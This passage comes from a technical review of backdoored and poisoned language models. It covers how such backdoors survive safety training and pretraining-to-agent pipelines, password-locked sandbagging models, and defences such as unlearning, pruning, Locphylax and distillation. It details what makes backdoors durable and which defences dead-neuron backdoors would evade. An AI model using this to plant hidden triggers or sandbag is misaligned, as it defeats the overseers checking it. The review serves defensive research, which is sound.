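The clearest result was that backdoors from full fine-tuning were much more durable than backdoors from LoRA. Backdoors were most fragile when the later clean training continued on the same LoRA matrices, because it could overwrite them directly. LoRA backdoors became more durable as the added matrices grew. They were almost as durable as those from full fine-tuning at a rank of 2,048, where the added matrices have as many trainable numbers as the original weight matrix in this model. Souly and colleagues had suggested a similar reason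 why a backdoor they planted in GPT-3.5 Turbo was fragile. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they think probably trains only a small number of weights.

Even so, some backdoors planted with LoRA survived well, and some planted with full fine-tuning faded. Backdoors lasted longer when the trigger openly asked for the behaviour, as in "Please mention cats in your response". Any good assistant would obey such a request, so it barely counts as a trigger, and training on clean instruction data probably reinforces the response.

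To compare durability fairly, the researchers plotted the trigger rate against the model's score on mathematics problems as training went on. Replacing the backdoored model's answer with nonsense one time in ten would lower both by 10%, so a useful removal method has to lower the trigger rate by a larger percentage than the mathematics score. Against the more durable model organisms, pirate training lowered the trigger rate by about 25% on average by the time the mathematics score had fallen by 10%, which beat this baseline but left about three quarters of the bad behaviour in place.

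The backdoor may have faded simply because any recently learned behaviour is fragile. To test this, the researchers trained the model on the answers to a knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, however, because memorised answers may need smaller changes to the weights than a backdoor does.

### Password locking

Researchers sometimes build model organisms that misbehave by default and behave well only when the prompt contains a password. The password lets them confirm that the model still has the ability it is hiding. In the 2026 study, researchers trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless the password was present.

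They then tried to recover the model's real ability by fine-tuning it, without the password, on answers from a weaker model. This was easier if the model had been trained with a password. Reducing the share of password examples in the original training made the bad behaviour more durable, and the researchers saw the same effect across their 15 backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour accessible, so later training can easily restore it.

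An even more fragile type of model organism misbehaves only because of an instruction in its system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation, rather than because of anything in its weights. Pirate training removed the bad behaviour without lowering these models' mathematics scores, probably because they learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the researchers left the instruction out during clean training and added it back for the test, the behaviour survived pirate training. It didn't survive training on normal answers to users who asked for pirate speech, which taught the model to disregard instructions.

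### Factors that made no reliable difference

Several factors that had seemed important for one backdoor made little difference across the larger set:

- Training the backdoor for longer didn't help past a certain point.
- Distilled reasoning made the backdoors slightly less durable, as in the replication and against the original claim.
- Changing the weight decay from 0.01 to zero had no noticeable effect.
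- Arbitrary triggers did about as well as meaningful ones, and narrow behaviours about as well as open-ended ones. Hostile behaviours may last a little longer than friendly ones, but the evidence is thin.

SOAP's advantage also disappeared when models were compared at the same loss of mathematical ability. Clean training damaged the SOAP-trained models much less than the others, so a defender could train them harder before reaching that loss. This seems to have cancelled any extra durability.

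The researchers tested how model size affects durability, using two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When they planted and removed the backdoors at a learning rate of 0.00003, those in larger models were mostly a little more durable. At 0.00005, the difference disappeared.

### Backdoors from pretraining

Sleeper Agents and its successors planted their backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model. An outsider who can only put text on the web would have to plant a backdoor during pretraining, and it would then have to survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million and 1, 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, followed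 by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

| Objective | Needs a trigger | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, and leaked more text than a hand-written attack except in the smallest model |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect |
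| Favour a product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

The fourth objective isn't a backdoor, since it affects everyone who asks about the topic. For the third, Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never properly learned the backdoor. Even before safety training, they couldn't write a coherent reply to a harmful request that contained the trigger. The result therefore isn't evidence that safety training removes such backdoors, although Souly and colleagues cite it as one that mostly failed to persist.

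Zhang and colleagues also repeated the gibberish experiment with less poison. At 0.01% of the pretraining text, the backdoor survived about as well as at 0.1%, and it was still clearly effective at 0.001%, or one million tokens. They count an effect as persistent if it is measurable after both stages. For most objectives they couldn't measure the behaviour reliably before fine-tuning, so their results show that an effect survived but not how much of it those stages removed.

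The 250 documents that were enough to plant Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, which is in the same range. But they tested that backdoor at the end of pretraining, not after later training stages, so the result doesn't show how long it would last. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor early in the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and continued training on harmless examples without the trigger. After 100,000 of these, the trigger's success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

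Their language-switching backdoors in Pythia and GPT-3.5 Turbo also faded when they trained the models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought the trigger rate below 30%. The examples contained no trigger but targeted the unwanted behaviour, so this was a stronger test than ordinary clean training and required the defender to know what the backdoor did.

### From pretraining to a working agent

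In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed backdoors through a longer sequence of training. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. The later training was supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all on clean data. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command.

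With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a trigger that occurred naturally in the user's request, the largest model's trigger rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string in a block of text attached to the request, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Models without poisoned pretraining never ran the command, and poisoned models ran it on at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent.

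Hu and colleagues used a more lenient measure for these rates than most experiments do. They let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the harmful command appeared at least once. If the chance were the same for every prompt, a rate of 92.7% would mean about 8% on a single try. They chose this measure because an agent in use would meet the trigger many times. This is reasonable for judging danger, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those from other experiments.

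Trigger rates also can't be used to measure erosion during the supervised stage here. They were low straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and reply. The backdoor behavior appeared once fine-tuning taught them this format. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the underlying association, but this would not have been visible in the output.

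Much smaller amounts of poison had a small lasting effect. With the rare string, one training run of the largest model at 0.0005% poison, or 2,500 documents, ended with a rate of 1.4%, while a run with twenty times as much poison ended with 0.8%. The lower rate with more poison suggests that both figures are mostly noise around a small effect. Even at 0.1%, the three runs varied a lot. One ended with a rate of 20.0% and the mean was 10.5%, so the other two averaged about 6%.

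Reinforcement learning had just as little effect on the coding agents of Zhan and colleagues, whose backdoors had already lost most of their strength in supervised fine-tuning. Over 150 steps of reinforcement learning on clean programming tasks, the trigger rates went from 8% to 7%, from 20% to 20% and from 7% to 8%. There were 100 test inputs, so a one-point change is a single input. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, which could still be chance. The supervised stage had lasted 3,000 steps, so its much larger effect may be partly due to its length.

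### Why the results disagree

Model size shows how little carries over from one experiment to another:

| Experiment | Parameters | Later training | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper Agents | Several sizes | Reinforcement learning | More durable |
| Replication | 8 and 70 billion | Helpful and pirate answers | Less durable |
| Study of 15 backdoors | 1.5 to 72 billion | Pirate answers | Slightly more durable at one learning rate, no difference at another |
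| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Supervised and preference training | Stronger prompt repetition, otherwise no clear pattern |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7 and 30 billion | Supervised and reinforcement learning | No consistent order |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Supervised, preference and reinforcement learning | Higher final trigger rate |

Hu and colleagues found the steepest trend. With the naturally occurring trigger, the final rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. But larger models may instead have learned the association better in pretraining, and the final rate is consistent with both explanations.

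The other differences between the experiments are just as large. Sleeper Agents used Claude models without prior safety training, while the replication used Llama models that already had it. The replication team couldn't tell which optimiser Anthropic had used, and in their own experiments the choice of optimiser changed the outcome for one backdoor. They also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't address the original findings on reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The agent experiments are consistent with the reinforcement learning finding.

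Sleeper Agents' central claim that a backdoor can survive standard safety training still holds. One of the five Llama backdoors survived every method the replication team tried that had acceptable drawbacks. But the evidence doesn't support treating this as the normal outcome. Many backdoors faded under fine-tuning on clean data, though these weren't specially designed to last, as the P-Trojan of Cui and colleagues was. Changing the model's speaking style often silenced those that didn't fade. The claim about distilled reasoning failed in both later studies, and no rule about model size fits all the results. The advantage of full fine-tuning over LoRA has better support, since it appeared on average across 15 backdoors, though mostly in a single 8-billion-parameter model.

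The replication team predicts that pirate training would also suppress the backdoors in the original Sleeper Agents, but they haven't tested it on those Claude models. Their results already give researchers a reason to try pirate training, or something equally crude, on any model organism before using that model to test a more sophisticated removal method. If the crude training works, the sophisticated method's success on the same model is weak evidence that it would work on a more persistent backdoor.

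## Removing a durable backdoor

Pirate training stops many backdoors from firing, but it reduces some of the model's ability and can leave the backdoor in the weights. Other defences target the backdoor more directly, by training it away or removing the neurons that carry it. The choice of defence matters for a ReLU neuron that is dead on clean data. The earlier example neuron, with w = (1, 1), b = −3 and v = 2, outputs zero on the clean input (0.5, 1) and fires on the trigger input (2, 2). Only fine-pruning comes with tests on networks whose backdoor neurons were known to be mostly inactive on clean data. The effects of the other defences on a dead neuron are inferred from how those defences work.

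### Unlearning a known trigger

Gradient ascent on triggered examples trains the model away from the backdoor's answer without specifying which answer should replace it. In a classifier, any probability that the backdoor's target class loses has to go to other classes, and Zhao and colleagues found that it can go to one class in particular. In that case, which they call trigger shifting, the trigger still controls the answer but produces a different one.

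The cause is visible in the gradient, as Chapagain and colleagues show. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. If the updates applied directly to the scores, one step of gradient ascent with learning rate η would change them by

target class: −η(1 − p_target)

any other class k: +η p_k

The other classes gain in proportion to the probability they already have, so the runner-up gains fastest and its lead keeps growing. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier of news articles answer "Sports". With a learning rate of 1, ten steps have this effect:

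| Class | Before | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sports (the backdoor's target) | 90% | 7% |
| Business | 6% | 82% |
| World | 3% | 9% |
| Science and technology | 1% | 2% |

That would be a fix if the article were about business. But the model uses the same weights for every article, so it may learn to link the trigger itself with business, whatever the article is about.

In a model with only two classes, lowering the probability of one class raises the probability of the other. An attempt to remove a backdoor can therefore reverse it, so that a trigger that made negative film reviews look positive now makes positive reviews look negative. The usual trigger rate misses this because it counts only the negative reviews that the model labels positive. Zhao and colleagues therefore put the trigger into reviews of both classes and compared the accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean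 data.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy, Robust Gradient Ascent, adds a penalty that weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds, so that it doesn't keep pushing probability towards another class. The method still includes the retain loss on clean data, and another term keeps the weights close to those of a clean base model. They tested it on BERT, the smaller DistilBERT and Llama-2 7B, and report that it removed the backdoors while preserving accuracy.

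Chapagain and colleagues later used it as a baseline, and their figures suggest that it limits trigger shifting but does not always prevent it. When the trigger was a fixed phrase in a film review, the repaired Llama-2 classified 91.2% of triggered reviews correctly, compared with 93.9% for a retrained model. For BERT the figures were 84.9% and 89.4%. The repaired BERT labelled only 3.6% of triggered negative reviews as positive, so most of its errors must have been positive reviews labelled as negative. If the two classes were equally common, it made this error on about 27% of triggered positive reviews. Some of these errors may reflect a general lean towards negative answers, since the model also misclassified 11% of ordinary reviews.

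Chapagain and colleagues' own method trains the model to give a clean text and the same text with the trigger added the same prediction and similar internal representations. The probability taken from the target class therefore goes to the classes the model predicts for the clean text. In 30 of 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack, the method came closer to a retrained model than the best baseline did. It also needs a training term that keeps the weights near their old values. Without that term, the share of triggered news articles that one Qwen model moved into the target class rose from 9% to 41%. Neither method worked on a Mistral model whose trigger was a rare sentence structure in news articles. The model still put about 69% of the articles from other classes into the target class, perhaps because the defence started from a poor estimate of the trigger.

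Plain gradient ascent sometimes works. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that ascent on true triggered examples removed even a robust backdoor from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. But the method was unstable and often overshot, which reduced accuracy on clean images. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failures of ascent to statistical dependence between the data to forget and the data to keep. Backdoors have this problem too, because a film review with a trigger in it shares most of its features with clean reviews.

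A known trigger activates the example neuron, so unlearning can change its weights. Trigger shifting could still leave the neuron in place. If the neuron had a separate outgoing weight to each class's score, gradient ascent might lower the weight to "Sports" and raise the one to "Business". The neuron would still detect the trigger and stay inactive on clean data, so the shifted backdoor would be as well protected from later clean fine-tuning as the original. Training on the correct answers avoids this because it does not favor strengthening the weight to another wrong class.

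Even if a repaired model no longer responds to the known trigger, the backdoor may be suppressed rather than removed. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that image classifiers repaired in this way still responded more than 90% of the time to other patterns that used the same internal direction.

### Unlearning one backdoor to weaken another

Bouger and colleagues propose that a defender who doesn't know an attacker's trigger could plant another backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearn it. This might also suppress the attacker's backdoor, because in their experiments, unlearning one of eight backdoors often suppressed others. In most of their models, however, they had planted all eight together in 50 steps of continued pretraining, which might have linked the backdoors.

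The Gaperon models allow a better test, because their French and German switching backdoors come from the original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the six other backdoors afterwards. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other. Removing the language backdoors also weakened one added after pretraining that made the model write in lower case, and vice versa. More triggered samples in the removal data strengthened the effect on other backdoors, at least in Llama 3.1 8B.

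The Bob and Alice backdoors survived the removal of other kinds, but removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that backdoors that use a fixed sentence rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. An attacker could use this type of backdoor, and the defender would have no way of knowing.

To explain the pattern, they measured how much each attention head and each feed-forward layer changed its output on triggered text during unlearning. They compared the changes from removing one backdoor with those from removing another. When the two sets of changes were close, the second backdoor's trigger rate was usually near zero. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets and the trigger rate averaged 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 in Qwen3-8B, and was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. The trigger rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below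 a threshold, then dropped sharply.

These correlations are weaker evidence of a cause than they look. Once a model stops switching to French, its activations on the French trigger are bound to resemble those of a model trained to stop, so the similarity may be partly a result of the suppression. The measure also requires knowing the backdoor's trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor has been removed.

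A dead neuron would probably resist this defence. If the attacker's neuron is inactive on both the clean text and the defender's own trigger in the removal data, its weights receive no gradient. The defence could still work through layers that the two backdoors share, for example by changing how the model selects its output language. The attacker's neuron would then still fire but have no effect, so the backdoor would be suppressed rather than removed.

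### Locphylax

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, base a full defence, Locphylax, on planting a known backdoor. The defender needs access to the weights and a set of clean examples, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or behaviour. In the main example, the defender trains the model to answer "What can I say" after either of two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". An extra loss pulls the model's final-layer representations of the two triggers together. The defender then trains the model to answer normally when inputs contain the new triggers.

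This works if the new backdoors take over the old one. Lin and colleagues found that after the first stage, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce the defender's phrase, and its representations lay close to those of the new triggers in the final layer. The second stage then corrects all these triggers together. In a Qwen model, they also disrupted individual attention heads in the layers that mattered most. Disrupting one head lowered the original trigger rate by about 40% on average before the defence, and by about 94% after the new backdoors were in place. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the new backdoors were. The old trigger therefore seems to have moved onto the new pathway, though the evidence comes from one model and one trigger phrase.

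The main tests used a single word, a short phrase and a passage of Shakespeare as the attacker's trigger. These are the average trigger rates over the three:

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41% | 90% | 90% |
| Distillation from a fine-tuned copy | 60% | 55% | 89% |
| Fine-mixing | 19% | 27% | 9% |
| Locphylax | 6% | 3% | 4% |

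Fine-mixing requires a clean earlier model, whose weights it blends with the backdoored weights before fine-tuning. Results vary much more between triggers than the averages suggest. Clean fine-tuning of Mistral reduced the trigger rate to 2% for the single word, but left it at 100% for the Shakespeare passage. Locphylax's worst result was a trigger rate of 9%, for the phrase in Mistral. That is low for a defence used without knowledge of the trigger, but an attacker who can try repeatedly can still succeed at a low rate.

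Lin and colleagues also tested Locphylax on backdoors inserted by editing weights directly or by corrupting human feedback, and trigger rates afterwards were between 0% and 8.25%. In another test, the backdoored model refused before giving the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the trigger rate to zero in both models tested, but the test had only 26 samples, and some simpler defences also reached zero in one model or the other.

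The takeover may not always happen. In Huang and colleagues' agents, the original backdoor sometimes persisted after training installed a second one. Locphylax adds the loss that pulls representations together because the natural takeover was incomplete.

Locphylax has the same weakness against a dead neuron as the defence of Bouger and colleagues. Neither stage trains the weights of the attacker's neuron unless one of the new triggers happens to activate it. The layers above could still learn to answer any unusual signal with the defender's phrase in the first stage and with a normal reply in the second. That would lower the trigger rate but leave the neuron intact, and further training of those layers might let its signal through again. The published tests measure trigger rates, not how easily the backdoor returns, so they don't show whether this could happen, even in the models in the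 table.

### Latent adversarial training

An older approach tries to activate the backdoor without its trigger. Latent adversarial training, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues applied to backdoors in 2024, searches for small changes to a model's internal activations that cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. It changes activations instead of the input, so it avoids the search for actual prompts that adversarial training relied on in Sleeper Agents. In tests on image and text models, it usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, both against unfamiliar attacks and on clean data.

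In principle, this can reach a dead neuron. The clean input (0.5, 1) has to move about 1.06 before its two values add up to 3 and the example neuron starts to fire. Training could then weaken the neuron. But that change is hard to find, because the search normally follows the gradient from the clean activations, and a dead neuron passes no gradient back to its inputs. The search would have to cross the boundary by luck, or because some other neuron pulled it in the same direction. If the defender changed activations above the dead neuron instead, the later layers might learn to ignore its output, but its own weights would stay the same.

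### Pruning silent neurons

Pruning doesn't need a gradient at the neuron it removes, so being inactive on clean data doesn't protect a backdoor neuron and makes it easier to find. In *Fine-Pruning*, the defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean data has fallen by a set amount, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

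In three backdoored networks, the first neurons to go responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changed nothing. The next group responded mainly to the trigger, and the backdoor failed once enough of them had gone. This took between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. After that, the defender was removing neurons that the normal task needed. With pruning alone and a limit of about four points on the loss of accuracy, the trigger rate fell to 0% for face recognition, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. Adding fine-tuning improved on this:

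| Network | No defence | Clean fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 29% |

Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The 29% for traffic signs overstates how much of the backdoor remained, because any wrong answer, including an ordinary mistake, counted as a success for that attack.

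The speech and traffic-sign results fit the explanation that fine-tuning can't change silent neurons. The face result doesn't, because fine-tuning alone completely removed that backdoor even though the network had neurons that responded mainly to the trigger. Neurons with a low average activation probably still fired on some clean images, so they weren't dead.

If the example neuron is truly dead on clean data, its zero gradient protects it from clean fine-tuning, but the network's output on that data also doesn't depend on it. Pruning the neuron sets v to 0, which leaves the output on clean data unchanged and stops the neuron from responding to (2, 2), to a stronger trigger such as (3, 3), or to anything else. The defender doesn't have to work out which dead neuron carries the backdoor, because removing every neuron that is dead on a dataset leaves the network's output on that dataset unchanged.

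Pruning neurons that are inactive on clean data can degrade the model on rare but legitimate inputs. A defender whose clean dataset never mentioned the weather, for example, would remove Voita and colleagues' "weather" neuron. A larger and more varied dataset reduces this risk. In models with SiLU gates, the defender has to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as inactive, and pruning then changes the output on clean data as well.

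### Finding the neurons by unlearning clean data

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look for backdoor neurons by damaging the network on purpose. Their method needs about 500 clean images for CIFAR-10, or 1% of the training data. It has three steps:

1. Gradient ascent on the clean images raises the loss until the network does little better than chance. This mostly damages the normal features and leaves the backdoor largely intact.
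2. With the damaged weights frozen, the method gives each filter (a group of weights that produces one feature map) a multiplier between 0 and 1. It trains only these multipliers to recover accuracy on the same clean images.
3. The filters whose multipliers fall close to zero are the suspects, and the method removes them from the original, undamaged network.

In one case, removing 41 neurons lowered the trigger rate of a BadNets backdoor from 100% to 0.20% without much loss of accuracy. The method beat the previous best pruning defence against 9 of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and all five on a subset of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

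The method can remove a dead neuron only if its first step makes the neuron fire. The gradient for a neuron's multiplier m is proportional to the neuron's output h, so if the output stays at zero, the multiplier stays at its starting value of 1 and the method keeps the neuron. The first step may make the neuron fire because it changes the layers below so much. Li and colleagues report that the network damaged by this step tends to give the backdoor's target label to every clean image, which suggests that the backdoor's neurons are firing. They then interfere with the recovery of accuracy, so training lowers their multipliers. The method would still miss a dead neuron whose inputs didn't shift far enough, so a defender has reason to prune silent neurons separately. This account is an inference, since the published results don't separate dead neurons from nearly silent ones.

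Later methods need less data. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first trains the network to widen the gap between the backdoor's class and the others, then prunes selected channels. It reports good results in convolutional networks and vision transformers with only 0.1% of the clean data.

### When a backdoor shares neurons with useful functions

Pruning works badly if the backdoor uses the same neurons as the normal task. A ReLU neuron can carry information in how strongly it fires as well as whether it fires. Suppose one outputs 1 when a face has a certain feature and 5 when the trigger is present, and a later neuron responds only to values above 3. The first neuron is active on clean data, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons first reaches it late. Removing it destroys the useful feature along with the backdoor.

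*Fine-Pruning* also tested networks in which clean and triggered inputs activated the same small set of neurons. In the face recogniser, accuracy on clean images was below 23% by the time pruning disabled the backdoor. In the speech recogniser, pruning that lowered the trigger rate to 13% also reduced accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor.

But shared neurons have gradients on clean data, so these backdoors lost some of their protection against fine-tuning. Clean fine-tuning alone lowered the trigger rate from 100% to 0% for faces, from 78% to 52% for speech and from 90% to 42% for traffic signs. Pruning followed by fine-tuning brought the rates to 0%, 0% and 37%. Moving a backdoor from silent neurons to active ones therefore makes it less exposed to pruning but more exposed to gradients. *Fine-Pruning* doesn't prove that this tradeoff applies to every backdoor. A backdoor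 in shared neurons may survive fine-tuning if the clean gradient doesn't oppose it, which the inner-product rule allows.

In language models, backdoors may often share components with normal behavior, even when the attacker does nothing to arrange it. Bouger and colleagues cite evidence that Gaperon's language-switching triggers act largely through attention heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. Removing those heads might disable the backdoor but could also damage the model's ability to write French.

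### Resetting neurons

A defender can also give a neuron new weights instead of deleting it. In *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024), Min, Pham and Sun apply this to the last layer of an image classifier, which has one output neuron for each class. Like Li and colleagues, they start with gradient ascent on a few clean images. They flag the output neurons whose weights change by an unusual amount and restore the original network. They then reinitialise the flagged neurons and retrain them on clean images, with a penalty that pushes the new weights to point away from the old ones. They report that this method beat five other defences across 12 types of backdoor.

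Min and colleagues expect backdoor neurons to change most when the network unlearns clean data, while Li and colleagues expect them to change little. Both can be right, because they examine different parts of the network. The output neuron for the backdoor's target class is also used for the normal task, so clean data affects it strongly. A hidden neuron that detects the trigger may hardly respond to clean data.

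This method could disable the example neuron if v led directly into a flagged output neuron. Clean data gives v no gradient, but reinitialising the output neuron replaces v anyway. The penalty also changes v, because the penalty depends on the weights and not on whether the neuron fires. The dead neuron's incoming weights would stay unchanged, so it would still fire on the trigger but no longer produce the old answer.

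A simpler approach would be to reset the dead neurons. The defender would run clean data through the network, find the neurons that never fire, give them new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. As with pruning, the output on that data wouldn't change, but the reset neurons could learn something new in later training. The reset would erase a backdoor that relied on those neurons, along with any rare function they served. Cetin and colleagues' random noise would have a similar effect, but none of the defences here specifically resets dead neurons.

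### Distillation into a fresh model

The most thorough option short of retraining on the original data is to replace the old weights through distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the old one (the teacher). If the student starts from random weights and trains only on clean inputs, it can't learn a backdoor from a neuron that is dead on those inputs, because the neuron doesn't affect the teacher's answers. This follows without an experiment, but only if the neuron's output is exactly zero and the inputs are truly clean. A backdoor that slightly alters the teacher's answers on clean inputs could leave a trace in them.

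In the Locphylax comparison, the distillation method uses a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model as the teacher and the backdoored model itself as the student, so its results don't test distillation into a fresh student. The student starts training with the old weights, which may be why trigger rates stayed between 55% and 89% on average. A fresh student avoids this problem but costs far more to train, and it may not match the teacher's ability. With a large language model, the cost may rule out this method for anyone who downloaded the model because they couldn't afford to train one.

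A fresh start also guards against subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, a teacher that prefers owls can pass on that preference through lists of numbers. Earlier research found that this requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Nearly all these defences use clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples to suspicious training data can create a backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers requested by a user called Michael and written by a copy of the model under instructions to answer in German. No list contained a German word, and the resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists from the ordinary model, requested under other names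 or none, the new model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

Extra training time doesn't explain this, since training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking teacher, and was zero when all or none did.

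Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always appear together, so the model can attribute the hidden trait to either one. The task is the larger signal, so it takes the credit, and the trait doesn't appear in ordinary conversation because that involves a different task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the trait when the trigger is present is

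L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples and stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated.

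Matching data mattered in each of the experiments. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German rate was zero. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on data that included 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled as 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4, without the patch, raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of other correctly labelled digits lowered it to 6.2%. The classifier nearly always labelled patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the added digits, so in this experiment the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new digits rather than creating one.

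The effect also has limits. A second model, Gemma-3-4B, learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. The language-model backdoor did not appear when the researchers trained with plain gradient descent instead of a version of Adam. Most of the experiments used small models and LoRA.

Clarke and colleagues added the clean data while the model was learning the backdoor, so their results don't show that clean fine-tuning strengthens a backdoor that is already in place. They also didn't measure how long their backdoors last. Their results do matter for screening, because a defender who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and sees no bad behaviour can't conclude that the batch is safe to mix with similar clean data. Training the test model on the intended mixture would be a better test, but the defender would still need to guess the trigger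 to see any bad behaviour.

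## Using durable backdoors to tag language models

The defences that remove an attacker's backdoor would also remove a fingerprint that a model's owner had added to recognise copies. Before releasing the weights, the owner trains the model to give fixed responses to several secret prompts, called keys. If a company later offers a suspiciously similar model, the owner prompts that model with the keys. If it gives enough of the fixed responses, it is probably a copy, even if the company has fine-tuned it.

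Comparing the weights directly requires access to them, and the company may let people use the model without releasing its weights. The comparison can also be misleading. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how far the weights of various models were from those of Llama 2 7B. Three unrelated models were at distances of 115 to 145, while models derived from Llama 2 ranged from 0.7 to 189.

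### What a fingerprint has to do

A fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning, and adding it shouldn't make the model worse. An unrelated model should almost never pass the fingerprint test by chance. Nobody should be able to claim someone else's model by making up a fingerprint afterwards.

The risk of a false match depends on the number of keys and on how many matches the owner requires. Suppose there are 10 keys, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each one, independently of the others. If C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of 10, the chance of at least three matches is

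Σ C(10, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i from 3 to 10

which is about 0.011%. Requiring more matches lowers this risk but makes it easier to miss a real copy whose fingerprints have partly faded. In the last column below, each fingerprint has a 40% chance of having survived:

| Matches required | Chance that an unrelated model passes | Chance that a faded copy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 99% |
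| 2 | 0.43% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.011% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.000002% | 37% |

An owner who requires three matches and tests 10,000 unrelated models should still expect about one false match. The risk is higher if the matches aren't independent, for example because all the keys share one response and some model often produces it.

Someone could forge a claim of ownership by searching a finished model for prompts that produce odd answers and presenting them as fingerprints. To rule this out, before releasing the model the real owner can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes the keys and responses without revealing them. In a dispute, the owner reveals the keys, and anyone can check them against the string.

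### From image classifiers to language models

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) were among the first to use a backdoor as proof of ownership, and their scheme already included cryptographic commitments. They trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of images. They also defined the mark's security in the style of cryptography, calling a backdoor persistent if removing it is no easier than training a new model. More exactly, any procedure that removes it must also be able to turn an arbitrary model into an accurate one in the same amount of time.

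This definition covers only people who don't know the secret images. Someone who knows them can train the mark away, which is why a key in some earlier schemes could be used in only one dispute. Adi and colleagues therefore describe a way to verify the mark by having the owner and a checker exchange messages, so that the checker learns whether the mark is present without receiving the secret key.

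A thief could also add a second mark to a stolen model and claim to own the model. Both marks would then work on the stolen copy, but only the real owner's would work on the original release.

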